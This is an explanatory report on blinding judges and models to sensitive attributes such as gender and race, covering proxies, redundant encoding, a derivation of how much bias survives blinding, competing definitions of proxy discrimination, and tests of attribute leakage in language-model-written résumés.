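# Hiding Sensitive Attributes from Judges as a Remedy for Implicit Bias

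## What blinding is and the three ways bias enters a judgement

Blinding means withholding a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, from whoever is judging a person or their work until the judgement is made. Orchestras, employers, journals, teachers and prosecutors have tried it, and programmers do something similar when they train a model without a gender column. Blinding is meant to stop judges from reacting to something that shouldn't matter, even when they don't realise they are doing so.

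Suppose a panel of three is hiring a claims analyst for an insurance company. One applicant, Maryam Haddad, has her name, photo and address at the top of her résumé, and the address is in a district where many immigrant families live. The rest of the résumé lists a degree from 2012, eleven years of claims work with a three-year gap in the middle, fluent Arabic, weekends spent coaching a girls' football team, and a score of 3 out of 5 from her last manager. An assistant deletes the name, photo and address and gives the panel the rest.

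In this report, a judge is any person, panel or model that evaluates people or their work, so the panel is the judge here. Someone who presides over a court is called a court judge. Haddad's gender, origin and age are sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics that should not sway the judgement and that the law often protects. The assistant used redaction, which means deleting or masking the words, fields or images that state or suggest such an attribute.

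Redacting the name "Maryam" doesn't guarantee blinding, because the panel can still read about the girls' football team, the Arabic and the year of the degree. Each of these is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute without being the attribute itself. *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2023) points out that a graduation year can trigger biases about age, and a hobby biases about social class or disability. For a model, the classic proxy is the postcode. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) explains that it can stand in for race in cities with a history of segregation. Leakage is the information about the attribute that remains in what the judge sees.

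Researchers measure leakage by asking people or models to guess the hidden attribute from the redacted material, and they usually report the result as an AUC (area under the curve). For gender and résumés, the AUC is the chance that a guesser who sees one résumé from a random woman and one from a random man rates the woman's résumé as more likely to be from a woman. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 means the guesser ranks four out of five pairs correctly.

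### Why a judge reacts to a group at all

Economists sort discrimination by motive. Animus means treating a group worse out of dislike or preference, regardless of its members' quality. For example, a panel member who doesn't want to share an office with an Arab colleague marks Haddad down, however good he thinks she is at claims work. Statistical discrimination means using group membership to guess at something unseen. The belief about the group may be accurate, but the guess can still be wrong about an individual. If a post needs two years of training, a panel might pass over a 62-year-old because people of that age retire sooner on average, even though this candidate means to work until 75.

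The belief can also be wrong. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) had one group of participants, the "workers", answer a series of questions. Another group, the "employers", looked at 20 worker profiles, which listed country, gender and age among trivia such as favourite drinks and films, and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two nationalities had done equally well on the questions. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse. An economist who assumed their beliefs were correct would have attributed the lower offers to animus against Americans instead. After seeing the true averages, the employers shifted their next offers in the direction that corrected the mistake.

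The motive matters a lot for some remedies. Facts can correct a false belief but will probably do little about dislike. Blinding doesn't depend on the motive, because a panel that doesn't know where Haddad's family comes from can't act on a dislike of Arabs or on a belief about them, true or false.

Psychologists ask instead whether the judge is aware of the bias. *Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy*, by Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, defines implicit bias by behaviour, as an influence of someone's group on a judgement, where the judge neither intends nor notices the influence. Many people equate implicit bias with a score on the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task, but those scores predict discriminatory behaviour rather weakly, and researchers still disagree about what they measure. Under the behavioural definition, policy doesn't depend on settling that disagreement,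 because what matters is whether judges treat groups differently without being aware of it.

Gawronski and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The first is biased weighting. In an experiment that Norton, Vandello and Darley published in 2004, participants chose between a man and a woman for a job. In one version the man had more education and the woman more experience, and the other version reversed this. Participants preferred the man in both versions and named whichever strength he had as the decisive criterion. Their reasons seemed sound in each version alone, so the bias was visible only when the two were compared. The second is biased interpretation, which has the most effect when the material is ambiguous. A teacher may find an English essay stronger when the student is White than when the student is Black, while the student's race makes little difference to how the same teacher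 sees right and wrong answers in a maths exam.

Judging a résumé is more like marking an essay than a maths exam, because it requires interpretation. The panel could read Haddad's three-year gap as drift and the same gap on a man's résumé as a sensible break, and feel both times that it was only reading what was on the page.

### Three entry points

Bias can enter the panel's verdict on Haddad in three ways, and most of the disagreement over blinding is about which of them accounts for the bias.

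1. The panel reacts to the group it thinks she belongs to. It sees the name or the photo and reads the rest of the page differently.
2. The panel puts a value on a feature that is commoner in one group than in another, such as an accent, a hobby or a career gap. It may mark down everyone with a three-year gap, men included, and more women have one.
3. The record was biased before it reached the panel. If Haddad's last manager scored women lower than men for the same work, her 3 ought to have been a 4.

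Blinding acts directly only on the reaction to the perceived group. Removing the name doesn't change how much a career gap counts against someone, and it doesn't change the 3.

That reaction is real, but its size varies widely. Sah (2023), in *Most people believe they don't see color*, writes that résumés with white-sounding names get twice as many callbacks as those with African American ones. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024) gives a much smaller figure. Both can be right for different employers and résumés. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms, which an earlier study had found to have the largest racial gaps in callbacks. Among applicants with no work experience, distinctively white names raised the chance of a callback by 13 percentage points, or 90%. Among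 those with one previous job, the gap was 4 points. A name seems to matter most when there is little else to read, so blinding probably removes more bias from school-leavers' applications than from résumés like Haddad's.

Even here, blinding only hides what triggers the bias and leaves the judge's associations unchanged. If someone on the panel connects Arab names with poor English, he will still do so next week, when Haddad comes in for her interview and he learns her name, sees her face and hears her accent. Fath and colleagues expect some of the benefit to carry over to the interview. They think people who screened blind will want to stay consistent and will keep trying to discount what they see. Their experiment stopped at the screening stage, so it didn't test this.

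The career gap can do harm in two ways. The panel may infer from it that the applicant is a mother and react to that, in which case the gap is a proxy that leaks what was hidden, and heavier redaction would help. Or the panel may dislike gaps themselves, in which case hiding Haddad's gender makes no difference, however well the assistant does it. Somebody has to delete the gap itself or ask whether gaps predict how well a person handles claims. Fath and colleagues make the same point about screening software that rejects anyone with a break in employment, which turns away more women even though it doesn't use gender. An employer may even choose such a rule for that reason. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) treats a policy against recent career breaks as a way of refusing women with young children without mentioning them.

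How much can a biased record matter? In a second experiment Bohren, Hull and Imas put men's or women's names on fictitious résumés and had a language model write a recommendation letter for each. The letters for men and for women differed markedly in language, as human referees' letters do. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications:

- set A had men's names and the letters written for men
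- set B had women's names and the same letters as set A
- set C had women's names and the letters written for women

Managers gave set A wages 21% higher than set C, and substantially better odds of being hired. Between A and B, where only the name differed, the gaps were too small to be statistically significant. Nearly all of the disadvantage therefore came from the letters, and a panel that read set C with every name blacked out would still have been reading women's letters. The managers were rating invented people, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real hiring, but the experiment clearly separates bias that enters through the name from bias that enters through the letters.

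Letting the panel see the group may not reliably correct bias that entered the record earlier. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, reports a laboratory task in which the researchers inflated the performance signals of one randomly chosen group and deflated those of the other. One set of participants assessed workers from these signals, and a second set worked from the first set's assessments. When nobody could see the groups, the distortion passed through uncorrected, as expected. When the researchers revealed the groups, explained the distortion and paid people for accuracy, the gaps stayed about as large. The first set corrected for part of the bias, and the second made no significant correction.

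Bias can enter a model's judgement in the same three ways. A biased record can affect the model twice, because past ratings may be both its input and what it learns to predict. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that nobody should presume a blind algorithm is free of bias, and that its designers have to show that it is in the setting where it will be used.

### Three aims

People recommend blinding for at least three reasons and often shift between them. They may want like cases treated alike, so that two applicants with the same qualifications get the same answer. They may also want to narrow the gap between groups in who gets an interview, or to hire better claims analysts.

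Treating like cases alike does not always narrow the gap between groups. If the panel had been quietly favouring women because the claims department is full of men, hiding gender would make it treat like cases more alike but would also widen the gap. Sah, Robertson and Baughman (2015) openly accept this kind of result in *Blinding prosecutors to defendants' race*. They note that punishment is harsher for White defendants in some contexts, and they want blinding to remove bias in either direction. An even-handed panel can also leave a wide gap between groups when schools and earlier employers produced it. Gawronski and colleagues count blinding among the most effective tools, but they also say that even-handed treatment can perpetuate old inequalities.

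Whether blinding helps a panel choose better people is a separate question. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Putting On Blinders Can Help Us See More Clearly* promises managers assessments that are both fairer and more accurate. Accuracy should improve where the hidden information only feeds dislike or a mistaken belief. An improvement is less obvious for the 62-year-old, because the panel loses a guess that was right on average.

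In law, disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact means that a rule falls disproportionately hard on a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Bohren, Hull and Imas use the example of Griggs v. Duke Power, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule ignored race, but the Court found it discriminatory because fewer Black employees had the diploma, in part because of discrimination in schooling, and the diploma had no bearing on whether employees could do the work. Blinding is a remedy for disparate treatment, but a completely blind rule can still have a disparate impact.

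### The case for blinding, as its advocates make it

The main argument for blinding is that prosecutors, like other professionals, "cannot be biased by what they do not know", as Sah and colleagues put it. If that is right, judges don't have to change their minds, know themselves well or take a training course for blinding to work, and it works on open bigots as well as on people with the best intentions.

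The alternatives to blinding all have drawbacks. Telling people to be fair can correct only the bias they notice in themselves. Sah and colleagues report that teaching people about unconscious bias often convinces them only that others have it. Judges can also imagine the two candidates' qualifications swapped and ask whether they would still prefer the same candidate. Gawronski and colleagues think this exercise can expose biased weighting but does much less about biased interpretation, because people apply it to their own reading of the facts, which is already biased. Collecting data on outcomes by race has had some success in prosecutors' offices, but it requires a lot of staff time and a boss who wants to act on the results.

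Fath and colleagues gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of facts they could ask to see about applicants for a mock job. Participants asked for a potentially biasing item 32.9% of the time when choosing for themselves and 21.4% of the time when choosing for somebody else. They asked for a name or a picture (37.3%) far more often than race or gender (17%), although a name or picture often reveals both. People seem to trust themselves more than others with such information, and to overlook how much a name reveals.

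Advocates disagree about how to respond to this. Fath and colleagues would leave the choice with managers but nudge them by having them tick what they want to see instead of what they don't. That lowered requests for biasing items from 32.1% to 22.3%. Sah wants blinding to be a policy instead of an individual choice. The experiment seems to favour Sah, since almost a third of participants still asked for the name or the picture under the better checklist.

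Advocates also point to precedents: drug trials, anonymous exam marking, orchestra auditions behind a screen, and police line-ups run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect. The psychologist Gary Wells proposed the blind line-up in 1988 and met considerable resistance, but by 2014 the US National Research Council was recommending it for every line-up. Some of these precedents are only loosely comparable to blinding résumés. A recruiter can sometimes guess a hidden attribute from a hobby, but the line-up officer has no such clue to who the suspect is, nor does the drug researcher to who got the drug. Blinding is still unusual in hiring. Fath and a co-author surveyed more than 800 human resources professionals, and 81% had never worked anywhere that used it.

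Sah and colleagues propose blinding but say it removes bias only to the extent that the judge can't infer race from the remaining information. They would remove photos and names, and also addresses where neighbourhoods are segregated. They worry that a defendant without a name will get less sympathy and a harsher decision, so they suggest replacing names with random race-neutral pseudonyms. Because any of these measures might fail or backfire, they ask for pilot tests before anyone adopts them widely.

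## What theory says blinding can guarantee

The one firm guarantee of blinding is that people whose files look the same get the same treatment, and nobody gains or loses because of their group. This holds if a judge's bias works only through the group an applicant seems to belong to, and nothing left in the file hints at that group.

Suppose, for example, that the insurance panel gives each file a fair mark and then deducts up to ten points, in proportion to how likely it seems that the applicant is a woman. With names visible, Maryam Haddad loses ten points and a man loses none. Without names or any other hint of gender, the panel can judge that likelihood only from the share of women among applicants. If that share is half, everyone loses five points, and the ranking is the same as an unbiased panel's. With a fixed pass mark, some men who would have passed with names visible now fail, but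 the deduction no longer depends on the applicant's gender.

Both conditions often fail, because files can reveal gender despite blinding and bias can affect their contents before the panel sees them. The same entry may also mean different things for men and for women. A consistent blind judge still gives identical files identical verdicts in all these cases, but that doesn't help women much if their files differ systematically from men's.

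### Redundant encoding

Computer scientists have turned the idea of blinding into a definition of fairness for algorithms. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, state that a predictor achieves fairness through unawareness if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. Anyone can check this by reading the list of inputs, but the definition is weak because the list doesn't show what the inputs reveal when a model combines them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of résumés without gender or ethnicity, which satisfy the definition even if the applicant's location carries much of the same information.

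The classic objection to blinding, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), is redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces a direct test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. This can do harm even if nobody knows the encoding exists. Dwork and colleagues were thinking of advertisers who hold months or years of someone's online activity. They argue that deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost surely doesn't hide that a man is gay, because an informal study had already predicted this from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

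Redlining, or denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is an old form of this. Dwork and colleagues add that the targeted group doesn't have to be a majority in the area. Refusing loans there hurts the group disproportionately whenever its share of the area's residents is higher than its share of the whole population.

Many weak proxies can together redundantly encode a sensitive attribute, even when none of them is strong. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly more common among women in the United States. A visit is almost no evidence of any one visitor's gender, but a browsing history contains many such cues.

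If ten independent cues are each 1.5 times as common among women as among men, each cue a person shows multiplies the odds that the person is a woman by 1.5. If the odds start even, they rise to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, for someone who shows all ten.

Hardly anyone shows all ten, though, and each missing cue is evidence the other way. If 60% of women and 40% of men show each cue, a typical woman shows six and lacks four, so the odds are only 2.25 to 1. With a hundred such cues, she typically shows sixty and lacks forty, and the odds are about 3,300 to 1. This is largely why redundant encoding is a more serious concern with browsing histories than with a redacted one-page résumé. Real cues also overlap, so they add up more slowly than independent ones. Someone who coaches a girls' football team may well have played for a women's team too, so the second fact adds little to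 the first.

*Classification* argues that when the other features contain enough cues, deleting the attribute changes almost nothing, because training finds the same information in those features and produces an essentially equivalent classifier. Its example is a hypothetical start-up that predicts income from DNA. Since DNA encodes ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, the model would use ancestry even if no one intended it to. Removing a few genetic markers wouldn't prevent this. The chapter acknowledges that a small set of carefully chosen features may contain no good substitute for the attribute.

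### How much of a penalty survives

The mere existence of proxies is therefore a weak argument against blinding. The effect of blinding depends on how much of the bias still gets through them, which can be calculated exactly in simple cases.

Say an insurer has two equally large groups of staff, A and B. A test measures their skill correctly. The average score is 60 in A and 50 in B, and the variance within each group is 100. Managers' past ratings equal the test score for members of A but are 5 points below it for members of B. The insurer trains a linear model to predict ratings.

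If the model is given the group, it learns the penalty exactly and predicts average ratings of 60 and 45, a gap of 15 where the true gap is 10. If it is given only the test score, it fits one line to everyone. Low scorers are more often in B, so their ratings are lower than their scores alone would explain. This makes the line too steep, with a predicted rating of 1.1 times the score, minus 8. The predicted gap between the groups is then 11, so hiding the group removes four of the five penalty points.

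| Test score | Fair rating | Blind model's rating | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| 60 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 70 | 70 | 69 | 1 |

The deduction now depends on the score, not the group. A member of A who scores 40 loses four points because of a prejudice against B, while a member of B who scores 70 loses only one. Blinding has reduced the average penalty on B, but members of A now lose points too, even though the managers had no prejudice against them.

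The surviving share, one fifth, follows from a general rule. It equals the R-squared from predicting group membership with the visible features. R-squared is the proportion of the variation in something that a prediction accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let G be 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A. Past ratings are Q − dG, where Q is a fair linear reading of the visible features and d is the penalty.
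2. A linear model that can't see G fits Q perfectly well, but in place of G it has to use Ĝ, the best linear guess of G from the same features. Its prediction is Q − dĜ.
3. The unfair part of the predicted gap is therefore d times the difference between the average Ĝ in B and the average Ĝ in A. Because G takes only two values, that difference equals Cov(Ĝ, G) / Var(G).
4. In a least-squares fit the error G − Ĝ is uncorrelated with Ĝ, so Cov(Ĝ, G) equals Var(Ĝ). The ratio becomes Var(Ĝ) / Var(G), which is the R-squared.

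In the example, the difference between the group averages contributes a variance of 25 to the test scores, and the spread within groups contributes 100. The R-squared is therefore 25/125, or 0.2. Multiplying the 5-point penalty by 0.2 gives the one point that remained.

The same formula covers a human judge who takes off points in proportion to a well-founded guess about the group. It doesn't cover a judge who ignores faint hints and reacts only when fairly sure, or a penalty that varies with the other features. Adding features to a file never lowers the R-squared, so the longer file reveals at least as much about the group.

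The rule also helps with interpreting recovery tests. Guessing the group from these test scores would give an AUC of about 0.76. That might be a serious leak for privacy, but blinding still removes 80% of the penalty.

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, start from the same kind of model, where the outcome depends on ordinary features plus a separate term for the group. They count any difference between the groups' predictions as unfair and split it into four parts. Two parts contain the weight on the group itself and disappear when that weight is zero, while the other two come from the other features. The groups' average features may differ, as they do in the test scores here. One group's features may also be more spread out, which puts more of its members at both extremes, so a high cut-off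 picks the groups at different rates even when their averages match. The paper's measure would count all 11 points of the blind model's gap as unfair, including the ten that reflect real differences in skill. If the goal is equal outcomes, blinding does much less than the surviving-share rule suggests.

### When the same file means different things

So far the visible features have meant the same for everyone. Now suppose the insurer's application form counts only the years of experience since an applicant's last career break. Women who have had a break then perform like men with two more recorded years, because the form leaves out their earlier experience. If a man with six recorded years applies alongside a woman who returned from a break five years ago, a blind rule ranks him higher, even though she performs like a man with seven years. The rule favors the weaker candidate without any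 prejudice on the panel or any leakage.

A panel that knew her gender and the usual effect of a break could correct for this. A form with a box for total years in claims work could too, and then the insurer wouldn't need to know who is a woman. Gender is useful here only as a proxy for information missing from the form, and it is a crude proxy because some women have had no break and some men have.

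In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, a post for the Gradient Institute, Reid and O'Callaghan use a simulation to show the same problem in a trained model. They invented a pool of job applicants, two thirds of them men, with two recorded features, experience and gender. Suitable women tended to have less experience than suitable men. They then trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whom the company had hired.

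Women made up 27% of the applicants the model selected when its inputs included gender. After Reid and O'Callaghan removed gender and retrained the model, the figure fell to 17%. The first model had given men a lower score than women for the same experience, which compensated for men's longer records. The retrained model could not do this, so it grouped suitable women with less suitable men.

Accuracy also fell, from 77% to 74%, but this is not very informative. The company had hired only about 20% of past applicants, so a model that rejected everybody would have been right about 80% of the time. The data are also invented, and the "correct" answers are past hiring decisions that may have been biased themselves. The simulation does establish that dropping gender can hurt the group it was supposed to protect. Reid and O'Callaghan say the effect varies and may make outcomes more equal on other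 data.

*Classification* gives a medical example. The right medication sometimes depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause, so barring the use of race in prescribing can harm the patient.

Dwork and colleagues respond to cases like these by requiring instead that similar people get similar treatment, with similarity defined for the particular task. Every pair of people has a distance between 0 and 1, and their chances of each outcome may differ by no more than that distance. If the distance between the woman with five recorded years and a man with seven is zero, they must have the same chance of the job. Using such a measure of similarity is the "awareness" in their title. Somebody has to set the distances, and they suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation. They call justifying the distances one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and they expect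 comparisons across groups to need human insight as well as data. Two people who disagree about how much a career break should count will also disagree about the distance.

### Substitution

A judge who can't see an informative fact may guess it from what is left. This is called substitution, and it can make hiding the fact worse than showing it.

Suppose the insurer won't hire anyone who seems more than 25% likely to have a fraud conviction. Groups A and B are equally large, and 10% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B have one.

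- If the insurer sees the convictions, it accepts the 90% of A and the 70% of B who have none.
- If it sees the group but not the convictions, it puts everyone in A at 10% and everyone in B at 30%. It accepts all of A, including those with a conviction, and rejects all of B.
- If it sees neither, and nothing else hints at either, everyone is at 20% and everyone passes.

Hiding the convictions alone hurts the people in B who have none. The insurer can no longer see the record that cleared them, so it judges them by their group's average. This is the main worry about "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. In this example, hiding the group as well solves the problem, so substitution isn't an argument against hiding names as such. But the choice of what to hide matters, because deleting an informative entry from a file can increase the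 pressure to use the remaining clues about the group.

Hiding the group can also lead to substitution, which Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, defines as using a proxy because the attribute itself is unavailable. If a judge believes that women take more leave but can't see who is a woman, hobbies and first-person phrasing become more useful for guessing. Some learning methods use every feature that correlates with the outcome, so they would use a postcode even if race were available. Showing substitution therefore requires comparing the postcode's weight with and without the hidden attribute, not just finding a postcode in a blind model. In the test-score example, the proxy's weight rises from 1 to 1.1 when the group is hidden, and the extra 0.1 is the substitution.

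### The price of being blind and equal at once

Many people want more than the same verdict for the same file. One common demand is equality of opportunity, which in this literature means that people who would do the job well pass at the same rate in every group. A stricter version also requires equal pass rates across groups for people who would do it badly.

A rule that uses group membership can easily meet such demands by setting a different pass mark for each group, and *Classification* explains that equal error rates generally require this. A group-blind rule can only raise or lower scores based on features that are typical of one group, so it has to rely on the leakage that blinding was supposed to remove.

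Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, examine how much accuracy is lost when designers can use the attribute in training but the rule cannot use it to decide about a new person. The best blind rule then adjusts each file according to how strongly it suggests one group or the other, with only small adjustments to ambiguous files. Hou and Zhang trace the extra errors from blindness to wrong guesses about the group. If the fairness requirement is very strict, a blind rule may have to give up so much accuracy that its predictions are no longer meaningful.

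*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting where a regulator holds data on race and the model must not reveal any individual's race to the company that uses it. Here too, the trade-off between errors, fairness and privacy is worse when the model may not use race when making decisions.

A tempting shortcut is to guess everyone's group and then make the rule fair towards the guessed groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that this doesn't work in general, a result it describes as probably folklore. An example with 400 applicants shows how far off it can be. Half are women, and the files fall into four types:

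| What the file suggests | Applicants | Women among them | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely a woman | 100 | 90 | None |
| Probably a woman | 100 | 60 | All |
| Probably a man | 100 | 40 | None |
| Very likely a man | 100 | 10 | All |

The employer's best guess is that the first 200 people are women and the other 200 are men. The employer selects half of each guessed group, so the selection rates appear equal. But this selects 70 of the 200 actual women (35%) and 130 of the 200 actual men (65%).

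Training a blind rule to equalise outcomes is also legally and morally odd. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that when other features correlate with the attribute, such a rule still treats the groups differently, but indirectly. For example, it might add points for coaching a girls' team, which would give a bonus meant for women to a man who coaches one, and nothing to a woman whose hobbies don't hint at her sex. If an employer has decided to help women, it seems more honest and more accurate to consider sex directly. The law may forbid that, and a blind rule can be a way to get a similar result without openly breaking it.

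### Which features count as proxies

Anyone redacting a file has to decide how much to remove. Haddad's Arabic suggests her origin, but it may also help her talk to claimants. It counts as a proxy in this report's broad sense whether or not it is useful. Philosophers and lawyers usually prefer a narrower concept, because for them calling something a proxy tends to imply that nobody should use it.

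Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts their theories into three families.

*Statistical theories* define a proxy by why it predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz hold that a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Their example is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic tests but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it does not improve predictions of future claims once one knows who has the gene. Hellman objects that this theory fails to cover redlining. A postcode predicts loan repayment partly through wealth and income, so it still predicts repayment after one takes race into account.

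*Historical theories* define a proxy by how its connection to the group arose. Johnson counts a feature as a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. The feature doesn't have to correlate with the group today. Johnson's definition covers the postcode, since past discrimination helped create segregated neighbourhoods. Hellman thinks it probably doesn't cover the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society.

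Under *intentional theories*, whether something is a proxy depends on what the decision-maker was trying to do. In 1979 the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for state jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law was sex discrimination only if the legislature had chosen the preference because of its effect on women and not merely in spite of it. On this view, neither the Facebook group nor the postcode is a proxy, and a machine-learning model would almost never use one, because nobody told it to pick out a protected group.

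Hellman doesn't think examples can settle which theory is right, because each theory describes a way people use the word "proxy". She would ask instead whether the law, or morality, should treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what makes discrimination wrong and why certain attributes are protected, so people who disagree about those things will keep disagreeing about proxies. The dispute also affects policies meant to help disadvantaged groups. Since the Supreme Court ended the use of race in university admissions, universities have had to ask whether favouring applicants whose parents didn't go to college counts as using a proxy for race.

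Tschantz compares many of the same definitions and concludes that the term covers several related concerns and has no single clear definition. He breaks them into elements, including how accurately a feature can recreate the attribute, whether the decision uses the feature, and whether the decisions end up associated with the attribute. Accuracy is a matter of degree, and he warns that an auditor who looks hard enough can call a great many features proxies and so needs to set priorities.

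For blinding, the statistical approach is probably the most practical. The insurer could check whether career gaps predict poor claims work among women alone and among men alone. If they don't, the gaps only help the panel guess who is a woman, and the assistant can delete them without losing useful information. If they do, deleting them removes information about how well a candidate would do the job, and the insurer has to decide whether the gain in fairness is worth that loss. The test doesn't work if the measure of claims work is itself biased.

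### The case for imperfect blinding

The redundant-encoding objection shows that blinding can't guarantee fairness, but blinding can still be useful. In the test-score example, imperfect blinding removed 80% of the penalty.

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, make this reply in detail, focusing on logistic regression. If gender is an input, such a model typically adds the same amount to every man's score. It then converts scores into probabilities along an S-shaped curve. Because the curve is steepest in the middle, the same addition in their example moves one prediction from 90% to 95% but another from 50% to 68%. With a cut-off at 50%, a modest average difference between groups becomes a large difference in who gets selected.

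An example of this uses census data from New York to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. A model that used education and sex predicted this for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's degree. A model that used only education had to use the same education threshold for both, and its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 70.0% for the first model.

Accuracy can hold up this well because the decisions that change are mostly close calls. If a woman has a 52% chance of earning that much, predicting "no" instead of "yes" raises the chance of a mistake by only 4 percentage points, compared with 80 points if her chance is 90%. Many models are therefore almost equally accurate but select quite different people. Höltgen and Oliver conclude that whoever uses a protected attribute should have to justify it. In their tests on larger data sets, leaving it out narrowed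 the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports a lending simulation in which removing the protected attributes did better than explicit fairness corrections. One explanation it offers is that the attributes were only weakly related to the other features in its synthetic data. That fits the R-squared rule, under which very little of a penalty remains when proxies are weak. The same result is less likely with real lending data, where postcodes and work histories reveal much more about the attributes. Gajane and Pechenizkiy also consider unawareness unsuitable where people can easily deduce the attribute and where credible surveys show structural barriers against the group.

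Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* that leaving out sensitive variables may harm equity between subgroups. They recommend training first on the full data so that the model doesn't overlook patterns in minority groups. This seems too strong as a general rule, because in the test-score example a model trained on the full data would have learned the managers' whole five-point penalty.

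The results differ mainly because the models used the attribute differently. In the New York data, the model used sex to lower women's scores, so removing it helped them. In Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation, the model used gender to make up for women's shorter records, so removing it hurt them. One can fit a simple model with and without the attribute to see which case applies. A human panel has no coefficient to inspect, so finding out takes an experiment in which some panels see the names and others don't.

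## Tests of whether a hidden attribute can still be recovered

A recovery test measures leakage by having people or a model guess the hidden attribute from redacted files, such as résumés, X-rays or police reports used by prosecutors. If a model does the guessing, researchers train it on files labeled with the correct attribute and test it on different files.

Researchers compare the score with chance, which is 50% when there are two groups of equal size. They should also compare it with the score possible from only the content that can't be removed. An employer can't redact the job someone is applying for, and because most nurses are women, the job alone helps a reader guess gender fairly well across applications for different occupations. Testing how well gender can be guessed within a single occupation shows what the rest of the file adds.

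If a classifier can predict a hidden attribute accurately, the attribute has leaked, but low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is poor. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a neural network to sort tweets by mood while a second network, the adversary, learned to predict the writer's race from the first network's internal representation of each tweet. Training also adjusted the first network to reduce the adversary's accuracy, which fell to about 50%. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the resulting representations, and it predicted race correctly 56% of the time. In another task, new classifiers reached 63% for race, 58.5% for gender and 57% for age. The gender and age figures were only about two points lower than without the adversary, so the procedure had removed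 very little of that information.

The AUC from a recovery test also gives a rough estimate of how much bias can remain after the attribute is hidden. Suppose the two groups are equally large and each group's scores from the guesser form a bell curve of the same width. Under the R-squared rule, the share of a penalty that survives is then z² / (2 + z²), where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has an area equal to the AUC to its left.

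| AUC | Share of the penalty that survives |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1% |
| 0.65 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 19% |
| 0.85 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 45% |
| 0.98 | 68% |

These estimates assume that the judge picks up everything the guesser does, which is often false for people.

### Résumés and biographies

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, tested résumés that language models had written in German. They took 30 real profiles from a job-matching company. The profiles listed skills and preferences but no personal details. They paired each profile with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women, so each model wrote 1,200 résumés.

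Leininger and colleagues then deleted the personal details and every mention of the name, and replaced gendered job titles with a common form. *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) became *Kauf-mann/-frau*.

The guesser was a simple classifier that counts words, gives rarer words more weight and relies on a handful of them. The researchers tested it on profiles it hadn't trained on and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data. Since the men and women had identical profiles, any accuracy above chance had to come from the way the model wrote.

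| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.5% | 0.900 | 50.0% | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 52.1% | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 63.6% | 0.683 | 50.0% | 0.499 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 50.0% | 0.503 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 68.7% | 0.686 | 56.6% | 0.579 |

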